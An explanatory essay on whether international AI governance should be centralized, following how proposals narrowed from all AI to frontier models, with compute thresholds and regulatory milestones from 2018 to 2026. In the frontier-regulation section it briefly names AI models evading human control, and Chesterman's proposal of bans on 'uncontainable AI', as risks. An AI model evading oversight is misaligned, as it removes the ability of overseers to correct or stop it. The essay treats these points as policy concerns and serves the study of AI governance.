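# How narrowing the object from all AI to frontier AI changed the case for centralization

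## What do centralization and frontier AI mean?

International AI governance is the body of treaties, standards and organizations through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. It is young and scattered, and since the late 2010s scholars and officials have argued over whether states should centralize it in one international body, much as they have done for trade. Around 2020, "AI" in this debate usually meant the whole technology, from medical software to weapons. From 2023, most proposals for a central body covered only frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

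### One institution or many

Centralization means placing the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of issues under one international institution. This definition follows *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), which treats centralization as a matter of degree. The definition doesn't specify how large the set of issues must be, so it covers both a body with strong powers over one narrow subject and a body with weak powers over a wide one.

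Trade is near the centralized end. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, which account for 98 percent of international trade, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the World Trade Organization?* If one member breaks the rules, the WTO can allow the injured member to retaliate with tariffs, and governments comply with its rulings nearly 90 percent of the time. Cihon and colleagues also describe a "chilling" effect outside trade, in which negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Even so, trade is only fairly centralized. The United States has vetoed new judges for the WTO's appeals court since 2017, and the last judge's term ended in 2020, so a government that loses a case can still appeal, but no judges are left to hear it. Countries have also turned increasingly to regional trade deals.

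Environmental protection has no counterpart to the WTO. *What We Know (and Could Know) About International Environmental Agreements* (Mitchell, Andonova and colleagues, 2020) describes a database of more than 3,000 agreements, some between two states and some among many. The United Nations has an environment programme, but states need not defer to it when two treaties overlap. Sometimes the treaties work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to amend the protocol to address this. Political scientists use the term fragmentation when one issue area has a patchwork of institutions that differ in scope, membership and often rules.

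Such a patchwork can form a structure called a regime complex. A regime is a set of principles, rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow in some area. A regime complex exists when three or more regimes overlap on one subject and no single one is in charge. For example, Orsini (2023), in *Regime Complexes as a Model of Multilateral Governance*, finds that four main regimes apply to forests, covering trade, climate change, biodiversity and indigenous rights, with many of the same states in each. Some scholars prefer to speak only of fragmentation because they doubt that the pieces form a structure.

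The overlap lets governments and lobbies choose between venues, a practice called forum shopping. When states negotiated rules under the biodiversity convention for sharing the profits from genetic resources, for example, business groups tried to counter those rules through trade and intellectual-property bodies. But a regime complex can also settle into a sensible division of labour, with each institution doing what it does well, so the lack of a central body does not by itself prove that governance has failed. Orsini describes complexes at different stages, from near-chaos to integration, and not all of them become integrated.

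### The price of getting everyone to sign

Any central body faces a trade-off between breadth, the number of member states, and depth, the strictness of its rules. Strict rules drive some states away, while rules that every state can accept will probably be weak. Climate negotiators have tried both broad agreements with weak rules and narrower ones with strict rules.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 prioritized depth. It set legally binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions and had a compliance system, but the limits applied only to industrialized countries that agreed to join and stay. Those countries produced about a quarter of the world's emissions when the protocol took effect (Bodansky 2016, *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*). The United States stayed out. The Paris Agreement of 2015 prioritized breadth. More than 190 countries adopted it, and each chooses its own emissions target.

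Much of the bargaining at Paris was over verbs. The European Union wanted to require every country to "implement" its target. The United States refused, largely for domestic reasons. A treaty with new binding targets would have needed the consent of the Republican-controlled US Senate, which was unlikely to give it. President Obama could join on his own authority only if the agreement stayed within his foreign-policy powers, went no further than carrying out the 1992 climate convention that the Senate had already approved, and required nothing that existing US law did not allow. Negotiators wrote the text to meet these conditions, so countries must pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving the objectives" of their targets but have no duty to achieve them. In the final hours, a draft appeared in which developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide emissions cuts. The United States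 objected, the French chair attributed the word to a clerical error, and it was changed back to "should".

Werksman (2020), who was a lead negotiator for the EU, recalls the dilemma in *Remarks on the International Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*. Accommodating the United States would weaken every country's obligations, yet an agreement that shut it out from the start was "unthinkable". The soft wording was partly due to China and India, which had also rejected Kyoto-style targets, but the United States was the reason for several of the specific retreats.

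The bargain did not hold, because a president who could join the agreement alone could also leave it alone. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the United States left in 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on January 27, 2026, three weeks after President Trump announced that it would also leave the underlying 1992 convention. It had no official presence at the UN climate talks in Turkey in November 2026, although Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, found US governors and lawmakers there promising a return. The other parties had accepted weaker rules to secure American membership, and those rules remained after the United States left.

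Broader agreements tend to be shallower, but breadth does not always reduce depth in equal measure. Paris requires little on results but a fair amount on procedure: each country must submit a new target every five years, go beyond its last one, and report regularly on progress. Bodansky points out that binding targets might have led governments to promise less, for fear of missing them, and that studies have not settled how much legal force changes what states do. Defenders of binding treaties blame Kyoto's troubles on the unwillingness of the United States and other large economies to act on climate change at all. If they are right, no legal form would have saved it. The trade-off is strongest when an agreement cannot work without a state that does not want to be bound.

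### AI as a general-purpose technology

How much this matters for AI depends on what the agreement covers, and AI as a whole is very broad. Economists use the term general-purpose technology for an invention that spreads through most of the economy, as the steam engine and electricity did. In *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a paper for the OECD, Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, appears to have the three marks they look for: it is pervasive, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions. *AI and the Economy* (2026) makes the same case for AI in general, and adds that the largest effects of such technologies often come from the later inventions they make possible. This makes a treaty on all AI hard to draft, because many of the uses it would have to cover do not exist yet.

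The uses that do exist have little in common. Consider three.

- **Medical imaging.** A program marks suspicious areas on a scan. If it is wrong, a doctor may miss a tumour or operate on a healthy patient. The natural check is a clinical trial, and the natural overseer is whoever approves medical devices.
- **Hiring.** A program ranks job applicants. It may mark down women or older workers across thousands of applications without any one applicant being able to tell. Finding this out takes a statistical audit of the rankings, and the law that applies concerns discrimination and employment.
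- **Weapons.** A program picks out targets for a drone. An error can kill civilians or set off a wider conflict. The law of war applies, armies keep most of the evidence secret, and states have been discussing limits under an existing convention on conventional weapons.

An expert in any one of these would be of limited use on the other two. Different states care most about each, and they might make different concessions. A single body for all AI would have to accommodate all these differences or limit itself to principles general enough to apply to both hospitals and armies.

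Economists call a technology with many uses, such as electricity, "general-purpose", but the term can also describe a single AI system. For most of AI's history, developers built each system for one use, and a program trained to read chest X-rays could do nothing else. Large language models changed this, because one model can summarize a patient's file, rank applicants and write code for a cyberattack. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) traces the regulatory concept to the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its maker puts it on the market.

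A regulator can therefore set rules for the model itself, and for the company that makes it, before anyone uses it, instead of regulating each use in places like hospitals and personnel offices. This approach is disputed. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) criticizes much model-level regulation as shallow because it tends to rely on technical proxies for danger. Regulators most often use the amount of computation that went into the model as the proxy.

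### Training runs, FLOP and the frontier

A large language model consists mainly of adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. At the start they are random, so the model produces gibberish. In a training run, the developer's computers give the model a stretch of text and have it predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They compare the prediction with the real token, calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust all the parameters slightly. They repeat this over trillions of tokens.

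Each step is ordinary arithmetic, and one can count it. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Training compute is the total number of these operations in the training of a model. For the standard kind of language model a rule of thumb gives a decent estimate:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *C* is training compute, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four to work out the correction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens of text (10¹³) therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run would last about 17 days on 10,000 specialized chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. It would last more than 450 years on one such chip, so only organizations with a great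 many chips can train models at this scale.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set one at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model in the example would fall a little below it. Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because a developer can work out how much compute a planned training run will use before there is a model to test.

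Compute is still only a proxy for what a model can do. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* warns that a compute threshold can catch harmless work that needs heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and can miss systems that reach the same worrying results by another route. Lawmakers can exclude the harmless cases by limiting the rule to general-purpose models. The missed systems are harder to deal with because the scale of initial training no longer explains all of the growth in capability, as *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) observes. The main alternative is a capability threshold, which applies a rule once tests show that a model has reached some level of ability, for example in cyberattack.

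Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but it is hard to define exactly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses "advanced AI systems" to mean systems that are highly capable and general purpose. The G7 group of rich democracies, in its Hiroshima Process of 2023, referred to the most advanced AI systems, while the EU singles out general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". These terms cover roughly the same few models, but the choice between a relative definition and a fixed compute threshold matters more over time. Some models will always be the most capable, and last year's leading model drops out of that group without becoming any safer. With a fixed compute threshold, more developers cross it each year as computing gets cheaper. A body responsible for the most capable models would therefore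 oversee a handful of companies indefinitely, while one that used a compute threshold would see its list grow unless somebody kept raising the number.

Either mandate would cover far less than all of AI. One body outlined by Ho and colleagues would set international safety standards for advanced models and perhaps monitor whether states and companies comply. It would not cover specialized programs that read X-rays or rank applicants, or most of the world's AI developers. Which arguments for and against a single international body change when it governs only a few developers and their large training runs, rather than every use of AI?

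## What did scholars around 2020 think a central body would govern?

Scholars worked out most of the arguments for and against a central AI body before governments paid much attention to large language models. The fullest account of them comes from Cihon and colleagues, three researchers at Oxford, Copenhagen and Cambridge, who presented it at a conference in February 2020. Canada and France had proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, but the United States vetoed it at the G7 the following year, and the talks moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Some academics wanted a new international agency and others wanted to leave AI to existing bodies, but Cihon and colleagues thought nobody had examined what the history of international organizations suggested about this choice.

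They found six considerations, some for centralization and some against it. They listed problems from across AI but left open how much of the technology a central body should cover, so these are only partly arguments about one body for all of AI.

### Six considerations

Cihon and colleagues argue that political power favours centralization. A body with authority over a whole subject can assert itself against rival organizations and its own members, as the WTO has done in trade. They contrast this with the internet, where separate venues deal with technical standards, crime, human rights and warfare. The UN's Internet Governance Forum discusses questions that cut across these venues, but it has no mandate to merge even their principles, let alone negotiate a treaty. They add that states facing a new technology tend to centralize somewhat more when they are unsure what they are dealing with,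 and that a central body could employ forecasters whose warnings would reach every part of the system.

A central body would also be more efficient and easier to take part in. When many bodies share a subject, each needs its own secretariat, asks its members for separate reports and meets in a different city. Environmental lawyers call this "treaty congestion". Poorer states and campaign groups cannot send delegates to every meeting. AI governance was already heading this way in 2020, with simultaneous meetings around the world and every organization needing the same scarce machine-learning experts. If companies can afford to attend and their critics can't, the companies are more likely to steer the regulators.

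But central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months. Central bodies can also be brittle, since lobbyists need to win over only one institution, and the public failure of a flagship body can discredit later, better ones.

The breadth–depth trade-off also counts against centralization, and the authors thought it would be especially difficult to manage for AI. The states that lead in AI are powerful and had already resisted international limits on landmines and cyberwarfare, so strict rules would probably drive them away. Splitting a subject into separate treaties would partly solve this, because a powerful state could ratify some and refuse others. Autonomous weapons, for example, might have separate treaties on testing standards, liability and when armies may use them. Climate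 policy offers a disputed precedent. The US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership won non-binding commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind, and some scholars think this helped. The authors count splitting as a point for decentralization because no single body would oversee all the treaties.

Forum shopping can have good or bad effects. Developed countries used it to move intellectual-property rules to venues that suited them, while campaigners used it to win a ban on landmines outside the forum where talks had begun.

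Policy coordination is the other consideration that doesn't clearly favor either centralization or decentralization. A central body reduces the risk of contradictory rules, but a regime complex can sometimes coordinate itself. Many organizations have worked to cut greenhouse gases within their own fields, often because the UN climate conference asked them to, and scattered trade agreements merged into the WTO, though this took decades. Defenders of decentralization argue that many institutions can try many policies and learn from the results. These scholars could not tell whether the bodies then working on AI would coordinate or conflict with one another.

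### Which arguments need AI to be many issues

The efficiency and coordination arguments for a central body depend most on AI being many issues at once. Suppose one organization handles vehicle safety, another privacy and another autonomous weapons. They duplicate offices and write contradictory rules because they are separate organizations, and they are separate largely because their subjects are. A single subject would bring less duplication and contradiction. Narrowing the object from all AI to frontier AI therefore removes part of the case for a central body, though it may also weaken the case against one.

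One form of the coordination argument still holds. Cihon and colleagues point out that some policies, such as rules on computing power or data, would affect nearly every use of AI. Even a body that governed only computing power would affect hospitals, carmakers and armies, and it would have to coordinate with whoever regulates them.

A central body's political power depends partly on the breadth of its remit. The WTO could influence environmental treaties because so many environmental measures affect trade. A body that governed only one part of AI would have less of this influence, unless other uses of AI depended on that part. The forecasting argument is just as strong for a narrower body, since one that watches a single fast-moving part of AI needs forecasts at least as much as one that watches all of it.

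The breadth–depth trade-off depends more on which states have to sign than on how much the agreement covers, though a great power may find a narrower agreement easier to accept. The UN talks on autonomous weapons were slow even though they covered only one application of AI, and frustrated activists were threatening to take the subject to another forum.

### A body for part of AI

The paper lists many issues for international cooperation, starting with potentially catastrophic ones: cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons, other advanced military uses and high-level machine intelligence. It then lists cybercrime, health care, self-driving vehicles and drones, surveillance and privacy, and the automation of jobs. It also calls for states to cooperate on using AI against climate change, and notes that the list is incomplete.

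They addressed the obvious objection that "AI" is a label for unrelated technologies and nobody can regulate it as one thing. They called this important but "not entirely convincing", because environment and energy are also hard to define and governments still have ministries for them. That reply is only partly successful. It shows that people can set up an institution despite a fuzzy boundary. But a national ministry has a government above it that can settle its disputes with other ministries, and international organizations don't. The environment is also these scholars' main example of fragmentation at the international level.

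Their better answer was that the body need not take on the whole list. It "could carve out a subset of interlinked AI issues". It could cover only the high-risk applications at the top of the list, or it could govern underlying resources, such as large-scale computing hardware or software libraries, instead of applications. They declined to choose because they wanted to weigh centralization in the abstract, and they expected the balance to change once somebody proposed a specific design. Still, their conclusions lean a little towards the smaller object, since the central body they describe as potentially beneficial has a "manageable mandate" and covers "a set of coherent issues".

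High-level machine intelligence is the item closest to later worries about frontier AI. Cihon, Maas and Kemp defined it, following a survey of AI researchers, as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their later article, *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), applies the same trade-offs to the possible development of such machines. It reaches the same two conclusions, that everything depends on the design of the central body and that states should monitor the existing patchwork for now. So at least one publication from 2020 considered centralization for this narrower case, and it still did not recommend a central body.

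In their 2020 conference paper, Cihon and colleagues also noted that the supply of computing power is highly concentrated. This worried them, and they doubted that a free market of competing institutions would serve everyone well when the great powers and a few suppliers had so much influence. Later advocates of a frontier body would see the concentration as an advantage, because a few suppliers are easier to watch than thousands of users.

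The 2020 paper therefore includes high capability, large-scale compute and concentrated supply, but does not combine them into a rule for every model above a given threshold of capability or training compute. High-level machine intelligence did not exist, so a body responsible for it could have studied forecasts but would have had no systems to inspect. A body responsible for hardware could have inspected data centres, but the same chips can train language models or run weather simulations.

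The paper also warned that advanced AI might shift the main risks outside the narrow mandate of an older institution. The same concern applies to any body whose mandate covers only part of AI, including one limited to frontier models.

### Two proposals and a defence of the patchwork

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization to govern nearly all AI, including self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, shopping recommendations, fraud detection, predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Their main concern was that national laws would conflict. One country's AI rules affect people and companies in others, and a government that has passed its own law can't easily withdraw it without political damage. They therefore argued that the organization had to start work before national policies diverged.

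They then asked how much power the organization should have. They thought one that could make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would be the better regulator, because breaches would be hard to detect and governments would be tempted to cheat on a technology that could change the balance of power between states. But they recommended starting with an informal organization that could issue only recommendations, guidelines and standards. AI was too new, states disagreed about too much, and nobody had settled the organization's purpose, its members or even which issues it would regulate.

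Erdélyi and Goldsmith's proposal had the widest object, so wide that they could not say what the binding rules would be about. They expected any later binding law to cover only parts of AI, through treaties on "certain AI applications" and instruments for "selected aspects of AI".

By May 2020, Erdélyi and Goldsmith had changed their minds about needing a new organization. Their revised paper (2020), which kept the title *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, names several newcomers that might do the job, including the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, UNESCO's project on AI ethics, a roundtable in Dubai, and the Canadian–French panel, by then renamed the Global Partnership on AI. They thought adding another body would be counterproductive as long as one of these could take the lead. They also saw problems with the candidates. For example, the OECD would have to find a way to represent countries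 outside its membership, and the partnership's mandate was still unclear. They still wanted one agency at the centre, and its remit would still be all of AI.

A February 2019 submission to the UN had an equally wide object but spelled out the long-term risks. In *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, Kemp, Cihon and colleagues advised a panel that the UN Secretary-General had set up in 2018, chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. They wrote that biased algorithms, cybercrime, self-driving cars and automated propaganda were already here or would arrive within five years, while mass unemployment, upsets in the military balance and high-level machine intelligence might come later. They thought the later problems could be far larger, but that how governments handled the early ones would shape what came after, so both should be "governed in tandem".

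The submission offers three components for a regime under the UN:

- **A coordinator** would get existing treaties and organizations to work together on AI, and would encourage states to negotiate new treaties on neglected problems.
- **An intergovernmental panel** would measure and forecast progress in AI, with a full assessment every three years and quicker reports when something urgent came up.
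- **A UN research organization** would build AI for public purposes with pooled government money, and might also study how to improve AI safely.

None of the three would license, inspect or punish an AI developer. Like Erdélyi and Goldsmith's proposal, the UN submission combines a very broad scope with modest powers.

Kemp, Cihon and Maas, who wrote the 2020 papers, all signed this submission, and within a year they had become less favorable to central bodies. In 2019 they used the UN Environment Programme as a precedent for a coordinator because it had helped bring about new treaties, including the 1985 convention on the ozone layer. In 2020 they cited it as a body that lacked authority. The definition of high-level machine intelligence changed too. In 2019 it meant a system that does about as well as an average human at most mental tests and economically relevant tasks, which is much less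 demanding than beating human workers at every task. An organization with a mandate over high-level machine intelligence would have had to choose between these definitions.

Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotization*, were much more comfortable with the existing patchwork. Their object was again broad, covering every use of AI and robotics that affects global security, from a biased algorithm that leaves somebody in financial distress to a nuclear war that AI sets off. Because these risks differ so much, they thought it "only natural" that most international regulation happens in forums for particular fields. They proposed no new central powers. Many of the existing forums, both inside and outside the UN, already shared lessons on cybersecurity, monitoring and reliability.

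Cihon and colleagues were less impressed by these forums because many had differing memberships, were not set up to deal with AI, and could not effectively enforce anything. The disagreement is partly about how well the forums worked, which neither side could measure in 2020. But the argument for leaving AI to specialized forums depends on AI's risks being varied. If the thing being governed were a few general-purpose models and the companies that build them, a forum for cars and a forum for weapons would each cover only part of what those models can do.

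The two sides overlapped. Ó hÉigeartaigh had also signed the 2019 submission, which accepted that some specialization by field was unavoidable. The debate was about how much central coordination the specialists needed.

### How clean was the break in 2023?

*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) also sets out a fairly detailed design for a central body that would deal with only the most dangerous AI. This International Artificial Intelligence Agency would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which spreads the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not turn it into weapons. Industry standards and national governments would handle most problems with AI, and the agency would enforce a worldwide ban on a few activities. Chesterman's most obvious candidates for a ban are "weaponized or uncontainable AI". Companies would not keep to such bans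 by self-restraint alone, and the bans would achieve little if each country enforced them differently.

Chesterman presented this two years before the better-known 2023 proposals for an IAEA for AI. Together with the options in the 2020 paper, it shows that scholars were considering a narrow body, as well as one for all AI, before 2023. The narrow body was one possibility among several, and most of the people who raised it did not recommend it.

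The way people drew the line still changed in 2023. The narrow objects of 2020 and 2021 were of three kinds: uses, such as cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons; properties that no system yet had, such as the ability to outdo humans at everything or to escape all control; and an input, large-scale compute. Frontier AI in the later sense is a set of existing products, whatever their customers do with them. Because these products exist and a regulator can list the companies that make them, frontier AI is more practical to inspect than high-level machine intelligence was. Frontier AI also differs from the high-risk subset of 2020. A small program that picks targets for a drone would have fallen within that subset but would fall outside most definitions of frontier AI.

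The earlier literature gives only limited support to either side in today's argument. Advocates of a frontier body can fairly say that serious scholars considered something like it years ago, but not that those scholars endorsed it. The objections about unwilling great powers also concerned military AI and high-level machine intelligence as much as everyday uses.

### Watch first, then decide

Cihon and colleagues concluded that states should monitor the existing patchwork of institutions before replacing it. A badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it would be hard to reform and would block better alternatives. They also suspected that the problem might not be structural. If the leading states do not want limits on military AI, a central body will not change their minds, and negotiating one could use up political attention that existing forums need.

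They suggested monitoring conflict, coordination, and what they called "catalyst". Conflict is the extent to which different bodies' rules and principles contradict one another. Coordination covers the steps those bodies take to work together, such as joint projects and liaison offices. "Catalyst" refers to whether the system fills its own gaps. Researchers could survey officials and experts, map which institutions cite which, and use language-processing software to look for contradictions between the institutions' documents. The OECD's observatory or the board that brings together the heads of UN agencies could review the results regularly, as the basis for a democratic decision about centralizing further.

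The weakness in this advice is that the paper does not say how much conflict, or how many unfilled gaps, should persuade states to stop monitoring and start building a central body. Its account of trade shows that institutions can take decades to resolve such problems, and it predicts that AI will develop quickly.

Their forecast that fragmentation would persist has held up. By March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought the search for a single institution had already faded, and *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2026) still describes a fragmented landscape with many centres. They could begin to answer only the question about gaps straight away. In 2020, international bodies for road traffic, shipping and aviation were starting to work on AI. They named two problems that international law did not clearly cover, AI-enabled cyberwarfare and high-level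 machine intelligence. Both came from the high-risk subset that they thought a central body might carve out.

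## How did the object shrink to frontier AI?

In 2020, scholars treated very capable AI, large-scale computing and the concentration of suppliers as separate concerns. In 2023, AI developers and academics described all three as properties of one product, the large general-purpose model, and proposed rules for that product alone. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, so people could now try such a model themselves.

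### What set large models apart

Language models get steadily better at predicting text as developers add compute, parameters and data. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) reviewed the evidence in *Frontier AI Regulation* and concluded that training compute correlates with the breadth and depth of a general model's capabilities. Lawmakers could therefore use the size of a training run to identify models that might be dangerous.

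Size is a much weaker guide to which dangers to expect. Particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have appeared suddenly in larger models. Some researchers call these jumps a "mirage" created by the scoring, because a test that accepts only exact answers shows no progress until the model gets a whole answer right, while partial credit would show steady improvement. Anderljung and colleagues reply that exact answers are often what matters, and that nobody knows beforehand which partial-credit measure would have predicted the jump. If they are right, a regulator can't wait for signs of a particular danger and has to start with the largest models.

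The biggest training runs were also too expensive for almost everyone, so a regulator could expect to deal with a handful of companies. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost roughly $100 million in compute alone and taken about 290 days on the 10,000 chips of the earlier example.

That was true only of training. Running a finished model costs far less, and copies spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them online. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues saw such cases as a reason to regulate during development, before a dangerous model could reach people no regulator controls.

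One general model could also carry several severe risks at once. The same paper gives the examples of helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, tailoring disinformation to each reader, mounting cyberattacks and evading human control. Rules for particular sectors, such as policing or power grids, work when the regulator knows who will use a system. If a developer offers a general model to everybody, the dangerous user may be a criminal outside any regulated sector. The specialized forums that Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh had preferred could miss such a user.

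### Three proposals in seven weeks

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post from May 22, 2023, had the narrowest object. In it, the OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever discussed systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most mental work. The three thought that within ten years AI might outdo experts in most fields and produce as much as one of today's largest corporations.

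OpenAI wanted "something like an IAEA" for such projects, an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely developers released a system. It would cover projects above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, and could look for them by tracking their compute and energy use. Companies might adopt some of these measures voluntarily at first, and individual countries might follow. Unlike Chesterman's agency, which would have enforced a few bans, OpenAI's would have supervised every project above the threshold.

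The post says companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. The founders thought existing systems posed risks comparable to those of other internet technologies, which societies could manage in the usual ways, and that applying the same standards to weaker systems would distract from the dangerous ones. They wanted the agency to work on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, and to leave individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. According to the Carnegie Endowment, UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea of such an agency.

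The founders also argued in the post that nobody could easily stop superintelligence, partly because it was getting cheaper to build each year and more groups were trying. If that continued, a compute threshold would work less well, because fewer of the dangerous projects would be large enough for an agency to notice.

Anderljung and colleagues set a lower bar, at the next generation of models. They defined frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The word "could" is important because they did not think any model then in use was dangerous enough to qualify, but they wanted regulators to assume that the next ones might be.

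The paper's definition of frontier AI leaves out narrow models, including dangerous ones. Researchers once told a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, some of them known chemical weapons. That program would not count as frontier AI. The paper's reason is that someone who builds a narrow model to find poisons intends the harm, or can at least foresee it, so lawmakers can address that case with more targeted rules. The developer of a general model, by contrast, may have no idea what it can do.

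They admitted that this definition was too vague for a statute. One possible fix they suggested was to exempt every model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which was perhaps more than any developer had yet used. Some of them preferred to define the frontier by novelty, so that rules would apply to any attempt to exceed existing capabilities without anyone having to judge the danger first. The paper was mainly about national regulation, particularly in the United States. It left an international regime for later and did not say what form it should take.

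Ho and colleagues took up the international question in the same month. They argued that billions of people already use AI, which makes it unlike nuclear material or aircraft, and that an international regulator could work efficiently only if it focused on advanced systems with significant global risks. They described four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
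- An Advanced AI Governance Organization, the standard-setting body described earlier, would also help states to apply its standards.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or build advanced models and give underserved countries access to them, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines.
- An AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power and access to models, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN.

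Of the proposed institutions, only the Governance Organization would be a regulator. Ho and colleagues left open whether the institutions should be new bodies or new tasks for existing ones, and whether another grouping would work better. They narrowed their focus to frontier AI but did not conclude that one institution should govern it. They also expected difficulty deciding which tools should stay uncontrolled, because the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available.

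### How far the other proposals had narrowed

These texts were not typical of the proposals made in 2023. That year, the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, by Matthijs Maas (a co-author of the 2020 papers) and José Jaime Villalobos, collected 49 proposals for new AI institutions. It sorted them by function, from building scientific consensus to distributing benefits, and the objects varied widely within each function.

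Some proposals were as narrow as OpenAI's. The campaign group PauseAI wanted an agency that would approve training runs above a certain size. Miotti's proposal would have put all advanced AI development in a single international facility and barred everyone else from exceeding a compute threshold. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy had earlier proposed a global watchdog with the authority to find and halt unlawful AGI projects.

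Other proposals had hardly narrowed their scope. Bak-Coleman and others wanted a panel to study the social effects of search engines, online banking and social media as well as language models, which is broader than AI. Mulgan and others proposed an observatory with a worldwide database of AI incidents. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a scientific body to advise governments on questions as basic as what AI is. Suleyman was then running Inflection AI, a developer of large models, so some in the industry were also looking beyond frontier AI.

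Proposals for more powerful bodies tended to cover a narrower range of AI. People who wanted a body to inspect data centres or forbid training runs usually limited it to the most advanced systems, while those who wanted one to gather evidence often had it cover all AI. Rumman Chowdhury, Ho's co-author, was an exception. She proposed a body that could make binding decisions about all generative AI and halt its use if necessary. Ho's Commission on Frontier AI was another exception, because it had a narrow remit but could only advise.

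The Institute for Law & AI review probably makes the narrowing look stronger than it was. It concentrates on new institutions, so it gives little coverage to people who wanted existing organizations to handle AI within their own fields, and whose proposals usually covered a broad range of AI.

### Governments adopt the term

In November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a joint statement. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with "relevant specific narrow AI" with harmful capabilities at that level. The British government's own definition, as the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted it at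 the time, mentioned only general-purpose models. The declaration therefore covered slightly more than the British definition, and more than the definition used by Anderljung and colleagues, who had deliberately excluded narrow models.

The signatories said they focused on frontier models because people do not fully understand the models' capabilities and so find them hard to predict. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also called bias, privacy, fairness and human rights "critically important", but mostly welcomed existing forums' work on these issues.

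The declaration exempts nobody because it is not binding. Its signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies that might differ between countries, support a network of safety research and meet again in 2024, but they did not propose an inspectorate. On the second day, according to a separate UK government statement (2023), ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta backed joint work on testing the next generation of models. China was not in this smaller group. Governments had accepted frontier AI as a subject for discussion but were still far from accepting an authority over it.

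### The line becomes a number

Two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set a numerical threshold for the models it covered. A company that trained a "dual-use foundation model" with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the federal government about its training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Both thresholds were provisional, and the Commerce Department was supposed to replace them with its own definition. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

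The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore carries systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. At the 2023 prices that Anderljung and colleagues used, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost about $10 million, less than the leading models of that year. The EU's threshold therefore probably covered models that were already on sale, while the American threshold was meant for the next ones.

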